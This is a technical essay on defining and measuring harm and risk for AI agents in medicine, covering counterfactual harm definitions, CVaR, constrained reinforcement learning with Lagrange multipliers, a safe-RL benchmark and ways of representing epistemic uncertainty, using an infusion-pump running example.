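Here *a* is the action the agent took, *x* is the context and *y* is what happened. The default action, or baseline, is *ā*, and *y\** is an outcome it might have led to. *U* is the utility, a number for how good the result is for the person affected. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the baseline, across the outcomes the baseline might have led to. Outcomes that would have left them worse off count as 0, so they do not cancel harm in other cases. "Harm" here means the size of a loss relative to a baseline, with no severity threshold.

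Take a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no treatment as the baseline. If a patient dies after taking drug 2, the probability that they would have survived untreated is 0.5, so the harm is 0.5. If the patient survives, the harm is 0. Since 20 per cent of patients die, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This assumes that the drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not. The full results for every 100 patients are:

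| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Drug 2 saves 10 more patients than drug 1 but kills 10 who would have lived, so the survival rates are equal. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the baseline. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

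To change this, they subtract a penalty of *λh* from the utility, where *λ* sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With *λ* = 1, drug 1 scores 0.8 and drug 2 scores 0.7.

They tried the method on a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole that researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the best average effect on symptoms was 19.3 milligrams a day. With *λ* = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. They also found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the average improvement. "Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms were worse than they would have been without the drug. The utility did not include side effects, so these figures illustrate the method and are not a guide to prescribing.

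Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding variable results. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for a woman called Alice and finds a trade certain to earn her an extra 10 dollars. An assistant that avoids variation never chooses the trade, because the trade leaves the variation unchanged. Instead, it reduces or cancels her investment, even though this lowers her expected return. An assistant that avoids harm never lowers her expected return, because it does not count ordinary market losses as harm it caused.

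Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed score for contexts, actions and outcomes will always prevent needless harm. This includes a score that penalises deaths after drug 2 more than deaths after drug 1. Under fairly weak conditions, at least one possible change in how outcomes depend on actions would make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent trained again after the change. They call a policy needlessly harmful if another action would do at least as well on average with less expected harm. The theorem doesn't show how often such changes occur in practice. Their own method needs an accurate causal model, and an agent with a wrong one could also cause needless harm.

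### Choosing the baseline

Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the baseline. Suppose a patient with the disease gets no treatment and dies. If a passer-by could have treated the patient but had no duty to, the natural baseline is no treatment, so the passer-by did no harm. If a doctor should have prescribed drug 1, which would have cured the patient with probability 0.6, the natural baseline is drug 1, so the doctor's harm is 0.6. The patient and the outcome are the same in both cases, but the harm differs because of a judgement about duty that is not part of the formula.

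Changing the baseline can also reverse a comparison. Drug 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment. But suppose drug 2 is the standard treatment, and a patient's response to one drug is independent of their response to the other. Then 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of patients would die on drug 1 but would have lived on drug 2, so switching to drug 1 has an expected harm of 0.16 by this measure. Switching from drug 1 to drug 2 has the same expected harm if drug 1 is the standard.

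For the infusion pump, the baseline could be no drug, a doctor's choice of dose or the pump the hospital already owns. A manufacturer would prefer whichever makes its product look best, so the hospital should choose the baseline before it sees the results. Varshney's definition avoids this problem because it needs no baseline. So does the definition in Guide 51, which counts any injury to people or damage to property or the environment as harm. But neither definition can distinguish a death the pump caused from one it failed to prevent.

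### A default outcome instead of a default action

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action. Under its definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that leaves them below the default level, and an alternative action could have led to a better outcome.

They object that under the rival definition, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the baseline, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about the drug, so the baseline should be no treatment. That gives the right answer, but it suggests that people may choose the baseline to fit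 the answer they already have in mind.

The two definitions also handle backup causes differently. Beckers and colleagues use an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Their test for causation can hold some actual facts fixed while changing others. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues can get the same result by ignoring some of the routes through which an action has its effects, but someone has to choose which ones.

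Keeping facts fixed can also give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. The officer doesn't attempt a rescue, so the first sniper doesn't shoot. If we keep that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so by Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier, though most people would blame the sniper who shot him.

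Beckers and colleagues' account is more useful for working out what a dispute is about. In one of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. It is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it doesn't have time to hand over control and steers into a safety fence. Bob is injured, but less seriously than if he had hit the stationary car. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed him but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had warned him. If he is right and a warning counts as one of the car's options, the car did strictly harm him. He and the manufacturer disagree about what the car could have done, and investigators can look for evidence on that.

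Choosing a default level of utility is no easier than choosing a default action. Beckers and colleagues say that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Both groups of researchers regard being able to vary the default as an advantage of their definitions.

Richens and colleagues' definition is more practical for an agent that chooses doses because it gives an amount of harm for each possible dose, which a designer could limit or weigh against benefits. Beckers and colleagues' definition only determines whether harm occurred, though they extend it to amounts in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). They accept that their test is very hard to compute in general, but expect real cases to need only small models.

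### Inferring an agent's expected harm from its behaviour

A hospital might want to know how much harm a learned agent expects a treatment to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer could infer about this without looking inside the agent. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and they call any probability calculated from that model a "belief". They also assume "grounding", which means that the model is correct about the results of each decision in the conditions where people observe the agent.

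Bellot and colleagues consider outcomes that are either good or bad, such as recovery and death. The expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient would recover under the baseline but not under the treatment. The observer knows the recovery rate under each, but never sees the same patient's outcome under both. The researchers conclude that an agent's behaviour narrows down what it could believe about harm, but doesn't determine that belief exactly.

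The formula in their theorem, as printed in the June 2025 version, seems to contain a mistake. For the two drugs, it puts the expected harm between 0.3 and 0.5, but the true values are 0 and 0.1. The printed limits actually apply to the proportion of patients who would recover both with and without treatment. If *p* is the recovery rate with the treatment and *p₀* is the rate under the baseline, their definition of harm leads instead to

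$$\max\{0,\; p_0 - p\} \;\le\; \text{expected harm} \;\le\; \min\{p_0,\; 1 - p\}$$

The lower limit applies because any fall in the recovery rate must come from patients who would otherwise have recovered. The upper limit applies because the treatment can't harm more patients than would have recovered without it, or more than fail to recover with it. For both drugs, *p* is 0.8 and *p₀* is 0.5, so the expected harm is between 0 and 0.2.

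These limits are sometimes narrow enough to be useful. If 99.9 per cent of patients recover with a treatment, the expected harm is at most 0.001. If 40 per cent recover with it and 50 per cent without, the expected harm is at least 0.1. The limits don't help much with the two drugs, because an agent whose model implied no harm could choose exactly the same treatments as one whose model implied that the drug kills a fifth of patients. This holds whatever share of that fifth would otherwise have lived, provided the share is consistent with the recovery rates.

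The recovery rates alone determine the limits, so a hospital with good trial data could calculate the same range without watching the agent. To learn more, it would need evidence about the causal model the agent uses. Grounding is also a strong assumption for an agent in unfamiliar conditions. Bellot and colleagues relax it, but this widens the range of possible beliefs.

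## Risk: average harm, worst cases and limits

Once the hospital has put a cost on every harm, it needs the probabilities to work out the risk of a policy. In practice it has only estimates. If it knew the probabilities exactly, it could be certain that policy A, which seriously injures one patient in 1,000 at a cost of 1,000 units per injury, has a risk of 1 unit per treatment. But this is an average, and two policies with the same average can harm patients in very different ways.

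### Many treatments and few

Minimising expected harm works best for a policy that many people will use. Suppose policy A injures 10 patients in 10,000, policy B injures 8, and injuries are independent. Over 1,000 treatments with each policy, B would cause more injuries than A about 28 per cent of the time by chance. Over 100,000 treatments, this falls to about 6 per cent, and over a million to roughly one in a million. A national health service that chose policy B could therefore be almost certain of having fewer injuries than with A, but a small clinic could not.

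A low risk per treatment also says little about the chance that somebody will eventually get hurt. With policy A, a patient escapes serious injury with probability 0.999. The probability of at least one serious injury in 1,000 treatments is

$$1 - 0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

The expected number of injuries is 1, but there is a 37 per cent chance of none, a 37 per cent chance of one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. Over 10,000 treatments, at least one injury is practically certain. To keep the chance of any serious injury in 1,000 treatments below 5 per cent, the hospital would need a policy that injured fewer than about 1 patient in 19,500.

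These figures depend on the injuries being independent. If the pumps instead shared a software fault that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a given year and would injure all 1,000 patients that year, each patient would still have a 0.001 probability of injury, and the expected number of injuries would still be 1 a year. But the chance of any injury in a year would fall from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and all 1,000 patients would be injured if the fault appeared.

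Varshney suggests that if doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average error. Taken literally, this advice would not help the hospital choose a pump. Almost any pump could kill someone, so almost all of them have the same worst outcome, however unlikely it is. The hospital needs a measure between the average and the maximum.

### The average of the worst cases

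Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) developed a way to minimise it for investment portfolios. Engineers also use it for autonomous systems, as *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes.

A new policy, E, causes a moderate injury costing 100 units in 1 per cent of treatments. The hospital lowers its threshold for harm to 50 units so that both this injury and the one caused by policy A count. Both policies have a risk of 1 unit per treatment.

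Per 100,000 treatments, policy A causes an average of 100 serious injuries. Its worst 1 per cent of treatments are those 100 and 900 in which nothing goes wrong, so the average harm in that group is 100 units. Policy E causes an average of 1,000 moderate injuries, which make up its entire worst 1 per cent, so the average harm there is also 100 units. The averages differ only further into the tail, where the worst 0.1 per cent is 100 serious injuries under policy A and 100 moderate injuries under policy E.

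| | Average over all treatments | Average over the worst 1% | Average over the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Policy E | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same results:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; Z-\eta)\big]\right\}$$

Here *Z* is the cost of a treatment, *α* is the worst fraction and *η* is a trial value for the cost at which that fraction begins. The formula takes the average amount by which costs exceed *η*, divides it by *α* to spread it over the worst fraction, and adds *η* back. For policy A with *α* = 0.01, the expression in braces is 100 + 0.9*η* when *η* is between 0 and 1,000. It is smallest when *η* = 0, so the CVaR is 100. For policy E with *α* = 0.001, the expression is 1,000 − 9*η* for *η* up to 100 and then rises, so the CVaR is also 100.

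The best *η* is the value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost that at most a fraction *α* of treatments exceed. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) uses *α* for the remaining fraction, so its *α* = 0.99 corresponds to *α* = 0.01 here.

They also warn against the common mistake of calculating CVaR by averaging all the costs above the VaR. For policy A with a worst fraction of 1 per cent, the VaR is 0, because 99.9 per cent of treatments cost nothing. The average of the costs above 0 is 1,000, ten times the correct answer. The worst 1 per cent has to include some harmless treatments, and the formula does this automatically.

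VaR alone is a poor guide to safety because it does not depend on how large the costs above it are. If each serious injury under policy A had a cost of a million units, the policy's VaR for the worst 1 per cent would still be 0. VaR can also understate danger when a hospital assesses two risks separately. Suppose two independent pumps each have a 0.8 per cent chance of causing a serious injury this month. Each pump's VaR for the worst 1 per cent of months is 0, but the chance that at least one of them injures someone is about 1.6 per cent, so their combined VaR is 1,000. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of both pumps together can never exceed the sum of their separate CVaRs.

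CVaR is also easier to minimise. A designer with a list of equally likely scenarios can choose a policy and *η* at the same time. If the loss in each scenario changes linearly with the settings she can adjust, *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) shows that this is a linear programme, which computers can solve reliably even when it is large. A neural network policy does not meet this condition, so a designer can still try to reduce its CVaR but may not find the minimum.

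The hospital still has to choose the worst fraction, and the table shows how much the result depends on that choice. For any fraction of 1 per cent or more, policies A and E have the same CVaR. The hospital must also decide whether to measure cost per treatment or over a longer period. If it gives 1,000 treatments a year and the injuries are independent, the worst 1 per cent of years have an average cost of about 4,400 units under policy A and 1,900 under policy E. CVaR for the worst 1 per cent therefore differs between the policies over a year but not over a single treatment.

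Moving further into the tail gives rare disasters more weight, but in practice the hospital would know least about the probabilities of those outcomes. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can perform worse than VaR when the model of the tail is wrong.

### Who bears the harm

An average over all patients can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose that 20 per cent of the patients on a ward are women and that a policy has a risk of 2.5 units for each woman and 0.625 for each man. The average is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1 unit, the same as for policies A and E, but each woman faces four times as much risk as each man.

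Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a limit on such differences, which they treat as a kind of safety factor. They divide people into a protected group *p*, defined by a feature such as race or gender, and an unprotected group *u*, and set a limit that we can write as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L \times I_p]}{\mathbb{E}[L \times I_u]} \le \frac{5}{4}$$

The loss *L* now depends on a person's features as well as on the predicted and true values. *I*ₚ is 1 for members of the protected group, *I*ᵤ is 1 for members of the unprotected group, and each is 0 for everyone else. The limit comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in American hiring. Under that rule, the proportion of applicants hired from a protected group should be at least four fifths of the proportion hired from the group with the highest hiring rate. Because the loss measures harm rather than a benefit such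 as hiring, Varshney and Alemzadeh turn the minimum of 4/5 into a maximum of 5/4. Varshney's earlier paper kept the minimum of 4/5 for the harm ratio, which would have put no upper limit on the harm to the protected group.

They describe the ratio as the "relative risk of harm", but the printed formula does not calculate that. Both expected values are averages over the whole population, with 0 for anyone outside the group. Each one therefore gives the group's contribution to the total risk, which depends on the group's size as well as the risk to each member. On the ward, women contribute 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 units and men 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 units, so the printed ratio is 1 and the policy passes easily. A policy that treats everyone alike can also fail. If 60 per cent of patients were women and the risk was 1 unit for everybody, the ratio would be 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

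To get the relative risk, we have to divide each expected value by the group's share of the population:

$$\frac{0.5 / 0.2}{0.5 / 0.8} = \frac{2.5}{0.625} = 4$$

With this correction, the policy fails by a wide margin.

The ratio compares harms rather than good outcomes, which matters because a test based on good outcomes would pass nearly any policy when harms are rare. If every harm on the ward is a serious injury counted as 1,000 units of harm, 99.75 per cent of women and about 99.94 per cent of men escape injury. The ratio of these figures is 0.998, far above four fifths, so a test based on good outcomes would show almost no difference between the groups.

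Even the corrected limit does not protect women on its own. The designer could meet it by raising the risk for men from 0.625 to 2 units, which would help nobody, so the hospital would also need to limit the risk to each group. Hiding the patient's sex from the agent would not fix the problem either. Varshney and Alemzadeh note in the Indian loans case that dropping the applicant's surname does not ensure fairness, because other features may be correlated with it. Similarly, the agent could infer a good deal about a patient's sex from their weight and height.

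### A limit on harm over a whole treatment

A pump makes many decisions during a treatment, although each treatment has so far counted as one decision with one outcome. A dose that is harmless now may be dangerous after two more like it. Researchers usually describe such problems with a Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the agent observes a state *s*, such as the patient's current readings, and chooses an action *a*, such as a dose rate. It then receives a reward *r*. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. An episode is one complete run, here one treatment.

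A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost *c* at each step and a limit *d* on the total. The agent has to find the policy *π* that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

The discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. For the pump, the reward might measure pain relief and the cost might be 1 unit for every minute of dangerously low blood pressure. The limit lets the designer state how much danger is acceptable and leave the agent to provide as much pain relief as it can within that limit. Otherwise, she would have to combine the two in a single reward and decide in advance how much pain relief justifies a minute of low blood pressure.

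The most common way to solve the problem uses a Lagrange multiplier *λ*, which acts as a price on cost. The agent maximises the reward minus *λ* times the cost, and the price changes until the expected cost meets the limit. Suppose the pump has only three possible policies and the limit is 2:

| | Expected reward | Expected cost | Score if *λ* = 0 | Score if *λ* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong doses | 10 | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |
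| Moderate doses | 8 | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Weak doses | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.8 |

1. Start with *λ* = 0. Cost has no price, so the agent chooses strong doses.
2. Compare the expected cost with the limit. Strong doses cost 4, which is 2 too many.
3. Change *λ* by a fixed step size times the difference, but never let it fall below 0. With a step size of 0.6, *λ* becomes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
4. Choose the best policy at the new price. Moderate doses now have the highest score. Their cost is exactly 2, so *λ* stops changing.

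A real learned agent has too many possible policies to list. It improves its policy gradually with batches of experience, and some methods update the multiplier after each batch, as *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) describes.

The process does not always settle. If the limit were 3 instead of 2, strong doses would be over it and moderate doses under it. With the same step size, *λ* would soon alternate between 0.6 and 1.2, and the agent would switch between strong and moderate doses indefinitely. The best solution is to choose between them at random with equal probability, for an expected reward of 9 and an expected cost of 3. This meets the limit, although half the patients get a treatment whose expected cost exceeds it. Similar swings occur in practice, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) is one of several attempts to reduce them with techniques from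 control engineering.

### Why the limit allows catastrophes

The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still allow an occasional terrible treatment. If the hospital sets the limit at 1 unit per treatment, policies A and E both satisfy it, and so does a policy that has a cost of a million units once in a million treatments and zero otherwise.

The limit does provide some protection, because if costs are never negative and their average is at most *d*, the probability of a cost of at least *k* is at most *d/k*. With a limit of 1 unit, the probability that a treatment costs 1,000 units or more is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. Policy A reaches that maximum, so the limit permits it but rules out any policy that causes costs this large more often.

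Discounting can weaken even this guarantee. With the common discount factor of 0.99, harm at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. A serious injury then adds less than 7 units to the discounted total instead of 1,000. Discounting makes sense for money, which can earn interest, but it is hard to see why an injury late in a treatment should matter less than one at the start.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome instead of the average cost. For example, the hospital might require that no more than 0.5 per cent of treatments cost over 50 units. As Sarykalin and colleagues explain, this is equivalent to a limit on VaR, so it has the same weakness, since a treatment that costs 51 units counts the same as one that costs a million. The choice of severity level can also reverse the result:

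| Limit | Policy A | Policy E |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | Meets it | Meets it |
| At most 0.5% of treatments cost over 50 | Meets it | Fails |
| At most 0.05% of treatments cost over 500 | Fails | Meets it |
| Average of the worst 0.1% at most 500 | Fails | Meets it |

A chance constraint suits a hospital that cares about whether harm crosses a threshold, such as a patient needing intensive care. If the severity beyond the threshold matters too, a limit on CVaR is better. A CVaR limit also implies a chance constraint, because VaR is never higher than CVaR for the same fraction. Researchers have combined Lagrange multipliers with both kinds of limit, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but most experiments still use expected cost.

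### A test of eight learning methods

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of the usual kind on simulated robots, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty each. In one task, a robot has to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas. In another, a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet on the ground. The researchers trained each agent for 500 million steps and repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. They then ran the final policies for 128 episodes and called a policy safe if its average undiscounted cost per episode was below 25.

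They compared seven methods for controlling cost with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores it. The results for the 24 combinations of task and difficulty were:

| Method | How it handles cost | Times below the limit | Times it had the highest reward below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains | 6 | 1 |
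| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate | 12 | 1 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 3 |
| P3O | Uses a penalty that grows while the cost is too high | 17 | 8 |
| PPOPID | Uses a Lagrange multiplier with a controller to damp swings | 19 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the expected cost and the size of each policy update | 20 | 6 |
| PPOLag | Uses a basic Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |

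The basic Lagrange multiplier method (PPOLag) kept the average cost down most reliably. On the easiest version of the goal task, it cut the cost from 100.4 under PPO to 24.9 while losing only about 6 per cent of the reward. On the hardest version, it cut the cost from 192.7 to 18.8 but lost nearly three quarters of the reward. On the hardest version of the walking task, PPOLag had an average cost of 1.4 but a reward of 0, so an agent can count as "safe" here without earning any reward.

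The counts also don't show how large each failure was. PPOPID exceeded the cost limit five times, but never by more than 1.5 units. PPO's average cost reached 1,245 on a task where a humanoid robot had to stay below a speed limit.

Agents that ended below the limit had often exceeded it while learning. The researchers examined this for four algorithms, PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS, on the easiest version of each task. On the speed-limit task, all four finished below the limit of 25, but only FOCOPS had stayed below it throughout. P3O, which most often had the highest reward below the limit, exceeded it by more than 100 per cent on average during training. Wherever PPOPID or PPOLag exceeded the limit, PPOPID did so by less, which suggests that damping the swings in the multiplier helps. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but an agent that learned on real patients would injure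 people before it became safe.

Tomilin and colleagues report average costs but not how often an episode's cost exceeded 25. An average of 24.9 over 128 episodes could mean that every episode had a cost of about 24.9, or that 13 had a cost of 245 each and the rest had none. A hospital would want to know which. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only limits on expected cost.

Newer work mostly uses the same test. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) adjust the multiplier in a new way and report that their agents kept average cost within the limit in all six test settings. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots to follow spoken or written instructions, is stricter and counts a run as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without any collision cost. This shows how many runs went wrong, but a light touch and a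 violent crash both count as failures.

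## Epistemic uncertainty: representing what the agent does not know

Average harm, CVaR and limits on cost all start from a probability distribution, and the hospital has only an estimate of one. The estimate can be wrong because the training data came from different conditions. It can also be wrong for kinds of patient who rarely appear in the data, because the model's assumptions then determine what the agent does, as Varshney and Alemzadeh note.

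Suppose the pump's records cover patients weighing 50 to 100 kilograms, and the doctors always gave 1 milligram per hour for every 10 kilograms. A straight-line rule fits these records perfectly, and so does a rule that levels off above 100 kilograms. For a patient who weighs 200 kilograms, the straight line gives 20 milligrams per hour and the other rule gives 10. Empirical risk minimisation gives no reason to prefer either rule, because both have an average loss of zero on the records. A designer who tried only straight lines would not notice that another rule fits equally well.

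An agent that returns a single dose, or a single probability of injury, gives no sign of what it does not know. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns such an agent an epistemic uncertainty of 0, because it "pretends to have precise knowledge". To represent its epistemic uncertainty, an agent needs more than a single distribution over outcomes, usually a Bayesian posterior, an ensemble of models or a set of distributions.

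### A posterior distribution

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible injury rates before any tests. The test results turn it into a posterior, which is a distribution over the same rates afterwards. For injury rates, statisticians often use the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), because the arithmetic is easy. It works as if the hospital had already seen *a* injuries and *b* treatments without one. After *k* injuries in *n* new treatments, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and its mean is

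$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

Policy A caused 10 serious injuries in 10,000 treatments and policy B caused none in 200. Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every injury rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, and the posterior mean rate is 11/10,002 for policy A and 1/202 for policy B. Under a Beta(0.1, 199.9) prior, which has a mean of one injury in 2,000 treatments, the posterior mean is 10.1/10,200 for policy A and 0.1/400 for policy B.

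| Prior | Mean injury rate, policy A | Mean injury rate, policy B | Probability that B injures more than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.11% | 0.50% | 82% |
| Beta(0.1, 199.9) | 0.099% | 0.025% | 7% |

With the same test results, the uniform prior makes B look more than four times as dangerous as A, while the other prior makes B look about a quarter as dangerous. The choice of prior hardly affects the estimate for A, which is based on 10,000 treatments, but it changes the estimate for B by a factor of 20.

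Neither prior is obviously right. The uniform prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives a probability of only 1 per cent to rates below 1 per cent, which is a strange belief about a medical device. The other prior would be reasonable if B resembled earlier pumps that injured about one patient in 2,000, but the hospital has little reason to assume this resemblance if B is a new kind of policy.

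More testing would settle the disagreement. If B completed 908 treatments in total without an injury, its mean rate would be lower than A's under both priors. Until then, a posterior shows how uncertain the hospital should be only if the hospital accepts the prior.

The mean also does not show how spread out the posterior is. Under the uniform prior, 95 per cent of the probability lies between rates of about 0.05 and 0.18 per cent for A, and between about 0.01 and 1.8 per cent for B. The width of this range represents the epistemic uncertainty, and B's range is more than ten times as wide as A's.

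### An ensemble of models

A neural network has too many parameters for anyone to calculate its posterior exactly, so designers often train an ensemble of several networks on the same task and compare their outputs. Each network starts from different random numbers or trains on a different random sample of the records. The designer takes the epistemic uncertainty to be low if the networks recommend similar doses for a patient, and high if they disagree. Because training takes a lot of computation, most ensembles have only five to ten members, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022).

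An ensemble works well for the 200-kilogram patient if some members extend the straight line and others level off. But if every member is a straight line, they will all output 20 milligrams per hour. They agree because they share an assumption, so their agreement is not evidence about the patient.

Policies A and B show a worse failure. Suppose the hospital estimates each policy's injury rate with an ensemble, and each member uses a random sample of that policy's test results, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. For policy A, most samples contain between 5 and 15 injuries, so the members' estimates differ somewhat. Policy B's original results contain no injuries, so no sample can contain one, and every member estimates a rate of 0. The ensemble therefore shows no epistemic uncertainty about policy B, even though it is the policy the hospital knows least about.

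The preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves more generally that, in one kind of neural network training, disagreement within an ensemble shrinks to zero even though ignorance remains. In another kind, where the networks fit the training data exactly, disagreement depends on how large the designer made their random initial weights. An ensemble is still useful for finding cases where the data allow more than one answer, but agreement among its networks is weak evidence of knowledge.

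### A set of distributions

A hospital that can't justify a single prior could use a set of them. Suppose it considers every beta prior that counts as two earlier treatments (*a* + *b* = 2), whatever its mean injury rate. The hospital updates each prior and keeps the lowest and highest posterior means, which are *k*/(*n* + 2) and (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 2). The range is 0.10 to 0.12 per cent for policy A and 0 to 0.99 per cent for policy B.

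Statisticians call a collection like this a credal set, and optimisation researchers call it an ambiguity set. It contains the distributions the decision maker treats as possible but includes no probabilities for which one is correct. Varshney and Alemzadeh use the same idea when they label the possible distributions with an unknown parameter *θ* and consider the worst one.

The advantage of a set over a posterior is clearest when there are no data. Policy C's tests included no patients with kidney failure, so the probability *q* that it seriously injures one of them is unknown. The risk on the ward is 0.098 + 20*q* units. A uniform prior on *q* has a mean of 0.5, which gives a risk of about 10.1 units. A hospital that had treated thousands of these patients and injured half of them would calculate the same figure. A set containing every value of *q* gives a risk between 0.1 and 20.1 units,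 which at least makes the lack of data obvious. Wimmer and colleagues also object that uniform distributions can't distinguish knowing nothing from knowing that all possibilities are equally likely.

The results still depend on which priors the set includes. If each prior counted as 200 earlier treatments instead of two, the range for policy B would be 0 to 50 per cent. A narrow set may leave out the truth, while a very wide one provides almost no information. Even with the narrower set, B's range contains all of A's, so the hospital also needs a decision rule before it can choose between them.

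### Splitting uncertainty with entropy

Designers often want a single number for each kind of uncertainty, so that they can tell whether more data would help. The most popular method uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. If an injury has probability *p*, its entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. Suppose an ensemble has *M* models, which give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_M with an average of *p̄*. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, and it splits into two parts:

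$$H(\bar p) = \frac{H(p_1)+\cdots+H(p_M)}{M} + I$$

The first part is the expected entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is under each model, on average. Researchers usually treat it as the aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, *I*, is the mutual information. It measures how much the outcome would reveal about which model is right, and it grows as the models disagree more. Researchers treat it as the epistemic uncertainty.

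With two models whose average probability is 0.5, the total is always 1 bit, but the split varies:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, both models give the injury a probability of 0.5. In the bottom row, one model gives it a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, so a single outcome would show which model is wrong.

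The numbers look less sensible for rare injuries. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.001 and the other gives 0.01. At 1,000 units per injury, the risk is 1 unit under the first model and 10 under the second. The total uncertainty is 0.049 bits, of which the mutual information is only 0.003. A designer who saw only these figures would conclude that the models roughly agreed.

Part of the reason is a limit in the formula itself, identified in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026). With a finite ensemble, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible whatever the models predict, and when the average prediction is very confident, the aleatoric part has to be larger. In the pump example, two models with an average of 0.0055 disagree most when one gives 0 and the other 0.011, and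 even then the mutual information is less than 0.006 bits. Ten models with the same average could reach about 0.018 bits, which fits the paper's finding that larger ensembles reduce the problem. Serious injuries are usually rare, so safety engineers will often work with predictions for which the formula is least able to detect epistemic uncertainty.

### Do the two numbers measure different things?

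Wimmer and colleagues checked the formula against properties they thought any measure of ignorance should have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the learner knows nothing. But under a uniform belief about the injury rate, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than ignorance.

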